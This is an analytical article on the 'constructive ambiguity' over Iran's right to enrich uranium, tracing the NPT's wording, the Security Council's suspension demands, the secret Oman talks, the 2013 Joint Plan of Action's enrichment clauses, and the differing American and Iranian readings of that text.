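# Constructive ambiguity over Iran's right to enrich uranium, from the 2013 Joint Plan of Action to Resolution 2231

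## The dispute over Iranian enrichment before 2013

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Low-enriched uranium is used as reactor fuel, while highly enriched uranium can be used in a nuclear weapon. Since the early 2000s Iran has insisted that it has a right to enrich uranium on its own soil, and the United States has mostly denied that any treaty grants such a right.

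On 24 November 2013, in Geneva, Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) reached an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action. It provided that a final deal would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme" but did not settle whether Iran had a right to such a programme. Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording that negotiators deliberately leave open so that parties who disagree on a point can sign the same text. The disagreement over Iran's right was about ten years old by then, and it began with enrichment technology.

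### Why one plant can make fuel or weapons material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Engineers separate the two by turning the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeding it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, a plant links many of them in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

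A handful of enrichment levels come up again and again in the Iranian case. The middle column below is simple arithmetic on the percentages.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Where the level matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | about 140 | Natural uranium |
| 3.67% | 26 | Power-reactor fuel; Iran's ceiling in the 2015 deal |
| 5% | 19 | Upper end of ordinary reactor fuel; Iran's ceiling in the Joint Plan |
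| 20% | 4 | Some research-reactor fuel; the start of "high-enriched" uranium |
| 60% | 0.7 | The level Iran began producing in 2021 |
| about 90% | 0.1 | Weapons-grade |

A plant making 3.67% fuel has removed about 114 of the original 140 uranium-238 atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Going from 20% to 90% means removing only about four more. By the standard formula for enrichment effort, and assuming that the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, a plant has done nearly two thirds of the work towards 90% material when it reaches 3.67%, and more than nine tenths when it reaches 20%. The percentages therefore understate how much of the work is done. An account of the 2013 diplomacy by the Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP) describes 20% uranium as "not close to weapons-grade", which is true in percentage points but rather misleading about the work remaining.

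The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons. To reach higher levels, an operator can feed enriched gas back through the machines or rearrange the piping between them. A fuel plant differs from a weapons plant in how the operator runs it, how much material is stored and in what form, and whether inspectors are present to notice a change. One Western official told MERIP he worried that Iran would build up capacity in full view of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and then find a pretext to leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Article X of the treaty allows a party that cites extraordinary events to withdraw on three months' notice.

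### The wording of Article IV

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, distinguishes member states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 from all others. Iran is in the second group. Under Article II, these states agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting of their nuclear material.

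Iran relies on Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. In the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the article begins, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of all parties "to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". The same sentence qualifies this right, which parties hold "without discrimination" and "in conformity with Articles I and II".

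Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to research, production and use of nuclear energy. The word "enrichment" does not appear there or anywhere else in the treaty. The closest wording is in Article III, which refers to international exchange of equipment for the "processing, use or production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes". Lawyers have developed rival theories about this omission. Enrichment is implicit in Article IV if producing nuclear energy includes producing the fuel, but not if so sensitive an activity would need to be mentioned explicitly.

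Article IV's link to Articles I and II is equally important. Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states, so the condition that applies to Iran is Article II. Even on the most generous reading, Article IV therefore does not protect enrichment for a bomb. States that doubt Iran's compliance with Article II can also dispute its claim to Article IV rights without denying that states in good standing have a right to enrich.

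### The Security Council's suspension demands

Suspicion of Iran grew in 2002, when the existence of undeclared nuclear facilities there became public. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) opened talks. According to *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Reed, 2006), Iran voluntarily agreed in November 2003 to suspend enrichment and reprocessing (the chemical recovery of plutonium from spent fuel). It broke the terms intermittently until November 2004, when it reached a more specific agreement with the E3. That arrangement collapsed on 10 August 2005, when Iran removed IAEA seals from its plant at Esfahan, which prepares the gas for centrifuges.

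Iran argued that it could end its suspension because the suspension was voluntary. Reed, who had little sympathy for the Iranian case overall, conceded the point, noting that neither the NPT nor the IAEA's statute gives the agency power to order a state to stop enriching. The Security Council does have that power, and it began using it in July 2006. The six resolutions below are those listed in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

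| Resolution | Date | Requirement on enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | Suspend all enrichment-related activities, including research and development |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | Suspend the same activities "without further delay"; first sanctions |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | Affirmed the demand in 1737 |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | Affirmed the demand in 1737 again |
| 1835 | 27 September 2008 | Comply with the earlier resolutions; no new demand |
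| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | Repeated the demand to suspend |

The suspension demands were legally binding, but Iran kept enriching. Reed bases their legal force on two articles of the UN Charter. Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in any other treaty, so even a valid right under the NPT would have to yield. The Council did not adopt Resolution 1835 under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with threats to peace, but that resolution required nothing beyond what the earlier four already had.

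Iran replied that its programme threatened nobody and that the Council therefore had no basis for dealing with it. Reed thought this argument hopeless, because the Charter lets the Council determine what threatens the peace, and she took Resolution 1696 to be such a determination. Her reading of the resolution is a little hasty. In the draft it adopted, as given in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006), the Council expressed concern about "proliferation risks" but made no express finding of a threat to the peace. Iran still objected in December 2006, when its representative called suspension an "unlawful demand", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006).

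Iran did not slow its enrichment program. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iran's Nuclear Programme in a Dangerous Poker Game* (2007) reported that two weeks after Resolution 1747, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced at the Natanz enrichment site that Iran could now make nuclear fuel on an industrial scale. After a near-agreement fell through in late 2009, Iran began enriching to 20%.

The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching but did not decide whether Iran had a right to enrich, and leaving that question open was the most useful feature of these resolutions for what came later. The preambles to 1696, 1737, 1747 and 1803 all recall the right of NPT parties to nuclear energy, in words taken almost directly from Article IV. The resolutions demanded suspension, which implies that enrichment might one day resume. In July 2006, Russia's representative described the suspension as an interim measure,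 and Britain's mentioned a procedure for reviewing the moratorium once confidence in Iran's intentions had returned.

The six powers were similarly careful. In June 2006 they offered Iran a long-term agreement, whose outline the Council later attached to Resolution 1747. As the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007) shows, they proposed to reaffirm Iran's right "to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" but did not mention enrichment in that pledge. By 2008 they had gone further, confirming in the preamble to the resolution in the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Restrictions on Iran's Proliferation-Sensitive Nuclear Activities* (2008) that, once confidence was restored, they would treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. Some of those states enrich uranium, so an Iranian diplomat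 could read this as a promise, while an American one could point out that it set no date and left the judgement about confidence to others.

### The two positions in 2013

Iran wanted explicit recognition of its right to enrich uranium. Mohammad Javad Zarif, its UN ambassador in 2006 and its foreign minister from August 2013, had told the Security Council on the day it adopted Resolution 1696 that the NPT recognised this right. In the talks of 2012 and spring 2013, according to MERIP, the six powers asked Iran to stop enriching to 20%, give up its stock of 20% uranium and halt work at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. Iran reportedly offered to suspend 20% enrichment and convert the stock to oxide, which is harder to enrich further, in return for relief from some banking sanctions and recognition of its right to enrich. Each side rejected the other's proposal.

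The United States replied that the treaty contains no such right. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in October 2013 that it had "always been the US position" that the NPT does not address enrichment at all. Secretary of State John Kerry said much the same in November. "Always" was too strong, however, because some officials in the Bush administration had held that the right did exist, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Iran have a 'right' to enrich?*

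The word "right" mattered to both sides even though Iran was already enriching. For Iran, it affected who would look like the wrongdoer. Henry Sokolski, who directs a non-proliferation institute in Washington, recalled a senior Iranian official explaining to him that if Iran is only doing what it has a right to do, its opponents look like bullies. The United States was worried about other countries, because an acknowledged right would belong to every NPT member in good standing. The Monitor named Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and South Korea as states that might exercise it.

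Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy at the White House until February 2013, told MERIP of a concern that Iran would claim "an unqualified right to enrichment", one that nobody could limit. Such a right would undercut the caps the six powers were seeking.

The two sides' positions on whether Iran would go on enriching were closer than their speeches suggested. Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on non-proliferation until May 2013, said in the same interviews that the American side had hinted it could accept an enrichment programme but had not yet been explicit. He called acknowledgement of the right "a big concession", to be held back until Iran showed that it would accept real limits. MERIP spoke to only three Western officials and two Iranians, and Samore and Einhorn had both left their posts by the summer, so these remarks are weak evidence of what the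 administration had decided. They are consistent, however, with reports that when talks resumed in October, Iran asked the six powers whether they still insisted on the Security Council's demands or would accept enrichment within agreed limits.

Negotiators can compromise on enrichment levels, stockpiles and numbers of centrifuges, but it is much harder to compromise on whether Iran has a right to enrich. The Monitor mentioned the option of leaving the right out of the agreement, but reported that the Iranians wanted it in writing.

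### What makes ambiguity constructive

The parties needed a sentence that mentioned enrichment, so that Iran could show it had gained something, but did not grant a right to enrich, so that the United States could sign. Constructive ambiguity is a technique for writing such sentences.

Constructive ambiguity differs from careless drafting. If two governments cap enrichment at 5% and forget to write down when the cap expires, the ambiguity is unintended, and they will probably be glad to fix it if someone notices before the signing. With constructive ambiguity, the negotiators don't want the text clarified, because any clear answer would lose them one of the signatures. Each side signs knowing that the other will read the words differently, so neither can fairly claim afterwards to be surprised.

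The other is an open agreement to disagree, in which the text states that Iran claims a right to enrich under the NPT, that the United States rejects this claim, and that nothing in the agreement affects either position. Such a clause is clear but harder to defend at home, because each government signs a text that includes the opposing claim. Hassan Rouhani, who called nuclear rights a red line in November 2013, would have returned to Iran with a written American denial of the right. The Obama administration would have had to show Congress a document in which Iran asserted the right and the United States signed anyway. An ambiguous clause lets each government describe the text to its own public in its own terms, for as long as it can tolerate the other doing the same.

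## How the 2013 enrichment wording was reached and what each clause says

Through most of 2013, American officials only hinted in public that they could accept uranium enrichment in Iran. At a secret meeting in Oman in March, an American delegation went further, telling Iranian diplomats that a deal could include a limited enrichment programme but refusing to call enrichment a right. The two sides were still arguing over that word on the last night of the Geneva talks in November.

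### The secret talks in Oman

Sultan Qaboos of Oman, who was on good terms with both the US and Iranian governments, offered to bring them together. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, authorised direct talks as early as 2011, according to Al-Monitor's *Inside the secret US-Iran diplomacy that sealed nuke deal* (2015). Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's foreign minister at the time, recalled that Khamenei attached conditions, in an interview summarised by Esfandiari (2015) in *Senior Iranian Official Reveals Details About Secret Talks With U.S.* The negotiators were to discuss only the nuclear issue, aim for quick, concrete results, and press Iran's demands, including its right to enrich.

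American and Iranian officials first met in Muscat in the summer of 2012 and made no progress. Jake Sullivan, an aide to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton who made the trip, described the pace of the talks to The World's *Things That Go Boom* (2019): "Statement. Interpretation. Statement. Interpretation." According to *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal*, an extract from Eizenstat's history of American diplomacy, the Iranians insisted that the NPT gave them a right to enrich for peaceful purposes. The Americans answered that Iran could import enriched uranium but not produce it. Iran had lost its foreign supply after the 1979 revolution and did not want to depend on other countries' goodwill again.

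The American position then changed. Eizenstat writes that President Obama expected military strikes to delay the programme by three years at most and to drive it underground, and that the other five powers already favoured allowing some enrichment. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, later defended the change in a newspaper article, writing that "in a perfect world" there would be no enrichment in Iran, but that nobody could "wish or bomb away" what the Iranians had learned (Burns 2015). Sherman told Harvard Kennedy School that Obama's measure of success was closing every path to the fissile material for a bomb. By that measure, Iran could, at least in principle, keep a small enrichment plant under close inspection.

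Burns took the new position to Muscat in March 2013. Einhorn told Al-Monitor (2014) that the message was American readiness to accept "a limited enrichment program in the context of an otherwise acceptable deal", but that it was not "a specific quid pro quo". According to Eizenstat, Ali Asghar Khaji, the deputy foreign minister leading the Iranian team, asked the United States to recognise formally that Iran had a right to peaceful enrichment, so that enrichment would not look like an American concession, and Burns refused. Eight months before the Joint Plan, the United States was therefore already willing to accept an enrichment programme but not to acknowledge a right to one, and the eventual compromise kept both positions.

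Salehi gives a different account, in which Khaji warned the Americans that Iran could not negotiate unless they recognised its right to enrich. He said the delegations stayed for three days, and that Sultan Qaboos then wrote to President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad that the American representative had recognised the right, and sent a copy to Obama.

There are reasons to doubt this. Salehi places Burns at the 2012 meeting, whereas Al-Monitor (2015) describes the first meetings as lower-level and preparatory, and dates the talks under Burns to March 2013. Iranian officials also disagreed about who had written such a letter. MEMRI (2015), which translates Middle Eastern media, reported that an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament attributed one to John Kerry, then a senator. Even in Salehi's account, the words were the Sultan's. A mediator keen to keep the talks going could easily have turned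 "the Americans will accept enrichment" into "the Americans recognise the right". Burns's refusal fits what Sherman and Kerry said publicly that autumn, so the American account is more likely. But if Iran's leaders believed the letter, they may have felt less need for the same words in a public agreement.

Khamenei's office suspended the talks until after Iran's presidential election in June 2013, which Hassan Rouhani won. In *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016), Burns said that the Iranians he had met under Ahmadinejad were cautious and, he thought, had authority only to explore. After the election he dealt with Abbas Araghchi and Majid Ravanchi, deputies to Zarif, the new foreign minister. They agreed to seek an interim deal first, because Burns thought that 35 years of mistrust made it impossible to reach a comprehensive agreement in one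 step.

By October the two delegations had a draft. Sherman then told the other five powers about the channel and the American acceptance of limited enrichment. Eizenstat writes that they were annoyed at being left out but went along. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WBUR (2013), counted at least five secret meetings since March and found that much of the later public diplomacy formalised what the two governments had already worked out. France and the others thus joined the negotiation after Washington had made the largest concession on enrichment.

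### Zarif drops the need for recognition

The six powers and Iran met in Geneva from 7 to 9 November and came close to a deal but did not reach one. DW's *Iran talks restart in Geneva* (2013) reported that the meeting stumbled over Iran's insistence on explicit recognition of its right to enrich. The draft was another difficulty. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that he had approved an American draft, which the Americans then circulated with French amendments "literally at the last moment". According to Iran Times' *Zarif takes 'right to enrich' off Big Six negotiating table* (2013), Lavrov saw no significant problem in the changes, but Zarif balked when he read them.

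On 15 November Zarif was still saying that an agreement that did not recognise Iran's nuclear rights had "no chance for success" (Business Standard, *No success in n-talks if rights not recognised*). Two days later he told the Iranian Students' News Agency that the right to enrich was non-negotiable, but that "we see no need for that to be recognized as 'a right'". He explained that the right is inalienable and all countries must respect it, according to the translation in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran says it won't insist on other countries recognizing its 'right to enrich'*.

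The other English versions agree on the main point. *Six powers must respect Iran enrichment right* (2013), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes Zarif as saying that the right "has no need to be recognized" because it rests on the NPT. Iran Times quotes him as seeing no need for any "new written recognition", which is slightly narrower because it concerns only what the parties would write down in Geneva.

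Zarif reasoned that if the NPT already gave Iran an inalienable right, a later agreement could neither grant it nor take it away, so Iran lost nothing by signing a text that left the right out. Demanding recognition is hard to reconcile with the claim that the right is inalienable, because it suggests that Washington has something to confer. The United States, which believed there was no such right, could also sign a text that left it out, so neither government had to change its view of the treaty.

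Zarif also addressed the American worry about precedent. Washington's opposition to enrichment rights for other countries, he said, "does not mean that they are opposing Iran's enrichment". Iran Times thought he had twisted the American position "mightily", but his account was close to what Burns had told Khaji in March. Zarif had separated the general legal question, on which the two sides could not agree, from the practical question of whether Iran would keep its centrifuges running, on which they nearly agreed. He told Press TV that full suspension was a red line.

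Zarif's statement gave Iran a reason to sign even if the text did not recognise the right, but it did not end the argument. When the talks resumed, Araghchi said that an agreement must recognise the right both in practice and in its text, Isayev reported on 21 November in *Iran's Deputy FM* (2013). Late on 23 November, a few hours before the deal, he was still telling Iranian reporters that the right "should be clearly recognised in the draft agreement", according to Bao Binh Duong's *Iran insists on their right to enrich uranium* (2013). He may have been bargaining for better wording, protecting the delegation from critics at home, or both.

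Zarif had meanwhile begun to ask for an enrichment programme instead. After meeting Catherine Ashton, the European Union's foreign policy chief and the six powers' representative, he said that any agreement "should include enrichment program for Iran" and that Iran would accept nothing else, as quoted in Tasnim's *Enrichment Right Non-Negotiable*. The United States had been willing to allow Iran a programme since March. The negotiators settled the wording in the days after the Ashton meeting and reached agreement at 4 a.m. on 24 November.

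### A right to nuclear energy and a programme of enrichment

The four-page official text, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), has as its central device two neighbouring sentences in the preamble that both begin "This comprehensive solution would". The one on nuclear energy contains the word "right", while the one on enrichment contains the word "programme".

In the sentence on nuclear energy, the parties agreed that a final deal would let Iran "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". They tied this right to "the relevant articles" of the treaty and added the condition "in conformity with its obligations therein". The six powers could easily write this because the right comes from Article IV of the NPT, nobody disputed that Iran had it in some form, and they had offered to reaffirm it in 2006.

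These additions can be read in more than one way. The drafters did not list the "relevant articles." Article IV conditions the right on Articles I and II, which concern nuclear weapons, but "obligations therein" can also include the inspection duties of Article III, which the United States accused Iran of breaking. "Fully enjoy" is also ambiguous. An Iranian reader can take a full right to include making one's own fuel, and can conclude that sanctions have kept Iran from enjoying it. An American reader can answer that Iran will enjoy the right fully only once it has met its obligations. Iran needed this sentence more than the six did, because it put the word "right" as close to enrichment as the Americans would allow.

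The sentence on enrichment provides that the final deal "would involve a mutually defined enrichment programme", with practical limits and transparency measures to ensure that the programme stays peaceful. The word "enrichment" mattered most to Iran because the Security Council had demanded for seven years that it suspend all such work, and now the Council's five permanent members had endorsed a document describing an agreed future in which Iran enriched uranium. Iran could not settle the size of the programme alone, however, because it had to be "mutually defined". These were the important words for the United States, which feared a right that nobody could limit.

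Neither phrase explains why Iran may have a programme. "Mutually defined" suits the American view, since a country does not usually need others to define what it is already entitled to do. It also suits the Iranian view, since a country can accept limits on how it uses a right without giving the right up. The verb "involve" is equally neutral. Iran could not accept "permit", which would have implied that the six powers had authority over its programme, and the United States could not accept "recognise", which would have implied that Iran was entitled to the programme before anyone agreed to it.

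No word connects the sentence on Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy with the sentence on its enrichment programme. In Geneva, Zarif told Tasnim that he wanted respect for "our right to peaceful use of nuclear energy, including enrichment". The drafters used nearly everything in that phrase except "including", which would have made enrichment part of the right. The Americans could not have signed that, and the Iranians could not have signed a statement that the programme did not derive from the right. Without a link between the sentences, an Iranian can read the programme as an example of the right, and an American can read it as a separate item in a list of what the final deal would contain. The Arms Control Association's *Myths and Misconceptions* gives the American reading, that acknowledging that a programme exists is not the same as acknowledging a right under a treaty.

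The conditional "would" also gave the United States some protection, though limited. The comprehensive solution had not yet been negotiated, so the United States was describing a possible deal, not consenting to enrichment on the day it signed. But the Joint Plan uses "would" almost everywhere, including for measures that both sides intended to carry out within months, so the word was no special reservation about enrichment. The Joint Plan also says "would involve" rather than "could involve", so a final deal with no enrichment would not match the description. Washington could still refuse to conclude a final deal, but it could hardly go back to demanding zero enrichment without abandoning the Joint Plan.

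### The limits left for the final deal

The parties returned to enrichment later in the document, in a list of elements for the final step. One item provides that the final deal would "reflect the rights and obligations of parties to the NPT". The item on the enrichment programme comes two places later, after one on lifting sanctions, so the right and the programme are further apart than in the preamble. The first item also doesn't specify which rights it means. Iran can read the plural as including enrichment, while the United States can accept it because it adds nothing to whatever rights the NPT contains.

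The item on enrichment is the most detailed the negotiators wrote on the subject. It repeats "mutually defined", adds "mutually agreed parameters consistent with practical needs", and lists the matters on which the parties would have to agree limits. The Joint Plan also contains an interim measure for most of these matters, so readers can compare what the parties settled in 2013 with what they postponed.

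| Matter to be limited | First six months | Left for the final deal |
|---|---|---|
| Level | No enrichment above 5% | The long-term ceiling |
| Capacity | No additional centrifuges at Natanz; no increase in capacity at Fordow, where 12 cascades stay idle | The number and types of machine |
| Location | No new locations for enrichment | Which plants may enrich |
| Stocks | Half the 20% uranium kept as oxide for reactor fuel and the rest diluted; newly made 5% gas turned into oxide | The size of the permitted stock |
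| Scope | Current enrichment research continues | Which activities and research Iran may pursue |
| Period | Six months, renewable by mutual consent | How long the limits last |

The six powers needed this list because it committed Iran to the principle that a deal would limit every part of its programme that affects how fast it could make weapons material. But the list contained no long-term numbers, and the phrase meant to guide the choice of numbers, "practical needs", was ambiguous. The Joint Plan of Action did not specify whose estimate of those needs would count, or for which year. Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's only working power reactor, at Bushehr, so a strict American estimate could be very low. An Iranian planner who counted the reactors Iran hoped to build, and wanted to fuel them domestically, could justify a plant many times larger than Natanz. The dispute over the right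 to enrich had become a dispute over quantities, in which compromise was at least possible.

The item's closing words, "for a period to be agreed upon", mattered most to Iran. They most naturally mean that the limits would last for this period and then end, while the programme continued. An opponent of enrichment could apply the words to the programme instead and argue that Iran would enrich only for a time. The grammar barely allows this reading, and it fits poorly with the promise at the end of the list.

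That promise takes effect once Iran has successfully implemented the final step "for its full duration". Iran's nuclear programme is then to have the same standing as those of other NPT members without nuclear weapons. The six powers had said something similar in 2008, on condition that Iran first restore confidence in its intentions. The 2013 version replaced that condition with a period of time, which was a gain for Iran because the period would end even if the six remained suspicious. The six kept some protection in the word "successful", although they named nobody to decide whether implementation had succeeded.

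The equal treatment clause comes close to saying whether Iran has a right to enrich, but doesn't say it outright. As with the 2008 wording, Iran can point to the treaty members that enrich and argue that equal treatment means freedom to enrich without special limits. The United States can reply that it opposes new enrichment plants in many member states, and that treating Iran like them concedes nothing about what the treaty allows. The clause's subject is again Iran's "programme", not Iran's rights.

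The Joint Plan let Iran go on enriching uranium up to 5%, although Security Council resolutions still in force required it to stop. Iran regarded that demand as unlawful and could not promise to comply, and the six powers could not announce in Geneva that the resolutions no longer applied. The Joint Plan therefore says that the "additional steps" between the interim measures and the final deal would include "addressing" the resolutions, a word that commits the parties to neither course. The stated aim is a "satisfactory conclusion" to the Council's consideration of the matter, which could come through Iranian compliance or a new resolution.

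All of this was subject to the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", which appears in the preamble and again in a note to the heading of the final-step list. The note applies the rule to "the final step and any steps in between", which excludes the first six months. Iran's halt to enrichment above 5% and the partial relief from sanctions could therefore begin before a final deal, but the long-term enrichment programme remained provisional. According to The World, Sherman compared the negotiation to a Rubik's cube because the number of centrifuges, the level of enrichment and the fate of each plant depended on one another. Under the rule, Iran could not treat the programme as already granted if talks failed, nor could the six hold Iran to permanent limits without lifting the sanctions.

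### Voluntary measures and disputed limits

The Joint Plan introduces Iran's interim steps with the words "Iran would undertake the following voluntary measures". Iran had a particular reason to want the word "voluntary". In 2005 it had argued that it could end its suspension because the suspension was voluntary. With the same word in the Joint Plan, Iran could stop enriching above 5% and still maintain that it was entitled to go higher.

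The verbs in the individual measures serve the same purpose. Iran "announces" that it will not enrich above 5%, and "has decided" to turn newly enriched gas into oxide, which presents both steps as its own choices. The six powers' measures are also called voluntary, but the drafters introduced them with "In return". The document therefore describes an exchange while letting each side present its half as a free decision. The six powers gave up little by accepting this wording, since they could withdraw their sanctions relief as freely as Iran could resume its work.

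Loose wording was more dangerous in the measures that inspectors would have to check. Three days after the signing, Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, compared the text with the White House summary. The summary, reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Interim Deal with Iran* (2013), lists a commitment to "[n]ot construct additional enrichment facilities", but the Joint Plan contains only the phrase "No new locations for the enrichment". In *The "Interim" Iranian Nuclear Deal*, Ford (2013) pointed out that Iran could read this as a ban on enriching uranium at a new site, but not on building one. He also noted that Iran promised no further advances of its activities "at" Natanz, Fordow and the Arak reactor, which in his view left it free to make advances elsewhere. On his reading, Iran could even install centrifuges at a new plant during the six months, as long as it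 did not feed them with uranium.

Ford was right that the White House had described a firmer promise than the one in the text. But he overstated the point by adding that Iran could keep making centrifuge components for an expansion. Under a footnote, Iran's centrifuge production during the six months "will be dedicated to replace damaged machines", and the Joint Plan gives inspectors access to the workshops that build centrifuges. To equip a new plant, Iran would have had to use machines it already had or violate the footnote.

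His complaint about the stock of 5% uranium has a similar weakness. He quoted the drafters' reference to uranium "newly enriched up to 5%" as proof that the stock would grow, but did not mention that the same sentence has Iran converting this material to oxide. The total amount of enriched uranium could still rise, but the amount in gas form, which can be fed back into the centrifuges, was not supposed to, at least once the conversion line was working. The drafters set no date for the line to start working.

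The missing dates also worried Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy. In *Making the Iran Nuclear Deal Work* (Clawson, 2013), he pointed out that Iran could wait five months before diluting any of its 20% uranium and still comply with the text. Iran had also promised to keep enrichment below 5% only for "the 6 months", and no provision extended that promise if the parties renewed the deal. Unlike Ford, Clawson thought the drafters had left some provisions vague on purpose. He recommended that American and Iranian officials use their secret channel again to agree on what those provisions meant.

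## What Washington and Tehran said the 2013 text meant

Both governments began explaining the enrichment wording to their own publics within hours of agreeing on it, and each knew roughly what the other would say. Before dawn on 24 November, John Kerry told reporters in Geneva that the first step "does not say that Iran has a right to enrichment", whatever "interpretive comments" others might make (State Department transcript, *Secretary Kerry's Remarks After P5+1 Talks in Geneva*, Kerry, 2013). Hassan Rouhani went on Iranian television the same day and claimed success on enrichment, adding, "Let anyone make his own reading" (translation by The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace).

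### Kerry's denial and the White House's qualification

Kerry made the fullest American case in *Interview With George Stephanopoulos of ABC on Iran Deal* (Kerry, 2013). When Stephanopoulos asked him for a yes or no on whether the United States recognised Iran's right, he answered, "We do not recognize a right to enrich." He argued that it was "very, very clear" that the NPT contains no such right, although every member has a right to a peaceful nuclear programme, and that under the Joint Plan Iran could enrich only by mutual agreement.

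Kerry's claim about the NPT was stronger than what a senior U.S. official had said four days earlier. In a background briefing on 20 November, the official said that Article IV is silent on enrichment and "neither confers a right nor denies a right" (U.S. Mission in Geneva, *U.S. Official*, 2013). The treaty's silence is reasonable grounds for not recognising a right, but Kerry presented it as clearly excluding one.

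The text gave more support to Kerry's point about mutual agreement. PJ Media's *Kerry Admits Iran Didn't Lose Right to Enrich, Goes After Pro-Sanctions Dems* (2013) reported that he told a House hearing on 10 December he had found "one, two, three, four" phrases of the "mutually agreed" kind in the Geneva text. The final-step item on enrichment alone contains four such phrases.

In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on First Step Agreement*, a reporter asked whether the text might contain an implicit right to enrich. A senior official replied that the United States had not recognised a right, "nor do we intend to", but that the next six months would test whether a final deal could include "some type of limited enrichment capability".

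On 3 December Bernadette Meehan, a spokeswoman for the National Security Council, confirmed that Washington was ready to negotiate a "strictly limited enrichment program". The Jerusalem Post's *White House* quotes her as saying that because the six powers would have to agree to the program's terms, it "is by definition not a 'right'".

Meehan's argument doesn't work, because a government that signs a treaty capping the size of its navy does not admit that it never had a right to one. She was more convincing when she warned that if the talks produced no strict limits, the United States would go back to insisting on no enrichment, because the long-term programme was still provisional.

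### What Rouhani and Zarif claimed

Translations of Rouhani's best-known sentence differ on what he said the agreement clearly states. The Iran Primer has him saying that "this right is clearly stated in the text of the agreement". In RFE/RL's version, the text clearly states "that Iran will keep enriching uranium". Two advocacy groups, MEMRI and Israel's Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, give nearly the same version as RFE/RL. The Jerusalem Center's version, in *Conflicting Expectations from the Geneva Document between the P5+1 and Iran* (2013), is based on Rouhani's own website.

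The difference matters because the Joint Plan never states a right to enrich, though several of its sentences assume that Iran will continue enriching. Rouhani probably made the more careful claim in that sentence. But he also said, in RFE/RL's version too, that the powers had recognised Iran's "nuclear rights", a phrase that could cover both the undisputed right to nuclear energy and the disputed right to enrich.

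Mohammad Javad Zarif was more careful with an American audience than with an Iranian one. He told NBC, "For me the right to nuclear for peaceful purposes incorporates the right to enrichment." By saying "for me," he presented the link as his own inference, which Kerry could hardly object to. In other remarks that day, which The Iran Primer also collected, he called "the recognition of the right to enrichment" the most important part of the agreement, though a week earlier he had said that Iran saw no need for recognition.

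Zarif also said at Tehran airport that the agreement emphasised "at two different points" that there would be no solution without an enrichment programme inside Iran, according to Tasnim's *FM Reiterates Iran's Preparedness for Final Solution to N. Issue*. Stephanopoulos paraphrased him as making a broader claim, that the agreement includes the right to enrich in "two distinct places". According to Slate, the Iranian news agency Fars put it in much the same way.

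The Joint Plan mentions a "mutually defined enrichment programme" twice and rights twice, so a quick count could seem to support either claim, but no sentence mentions both enrichment and rights.

Iranian officials went furthest beyond the text when they spoke about limits on enrichment. Abbas Araghchi said in Azernews' *Iran's uranium enrichment right can not be limited* (2013) that other countries could neither grant nor limit Iran's right to enrich. On 29 November Zarif said that Iran would decide the level of enrichment "according to its needs". AFP's *Foreign Minister Zarif* (2013) noted that this appeared to conflict with the Geneva text.

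Yet four days earlier, Zarif had told Iranian viewers that the two sides would negotiate the programme's dimensions and that Kerry "did not say something new" about this. In the same transcript, which the Jerusalem Center took from BBC Monitoring, he also suggests that the talks might end in a larger programme. The Joint Plan does not exclude that outcome.

| Claim | Words that support it | Where it goes beyond the text |
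|---|---|---|
| Kerry: the document grants no right to enrich | No sentence grants one | It does not |
| Kerry: the talks will settle "whether or not" Iran may enrich | "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" | The final deal "would involve" a programme |
| Meehan: a programme that needs consent is not a right | "Mutually agreed parameters" | The text gives no legal basis for the programme, in either direction |
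| Rouhani: enrichment continues "as before" | Iran stops only enrichment "over 5%" | Work at 20% ends, and Iran may not add centrifuges |
| Zarif: the right to nuclear energy includes enrichment | "Right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" | No words join the right to enrichment |
| Zarif: no solution without enrichment inside Iran | "Mutually defined enrichment programme", twice | The location is still to be agreed |
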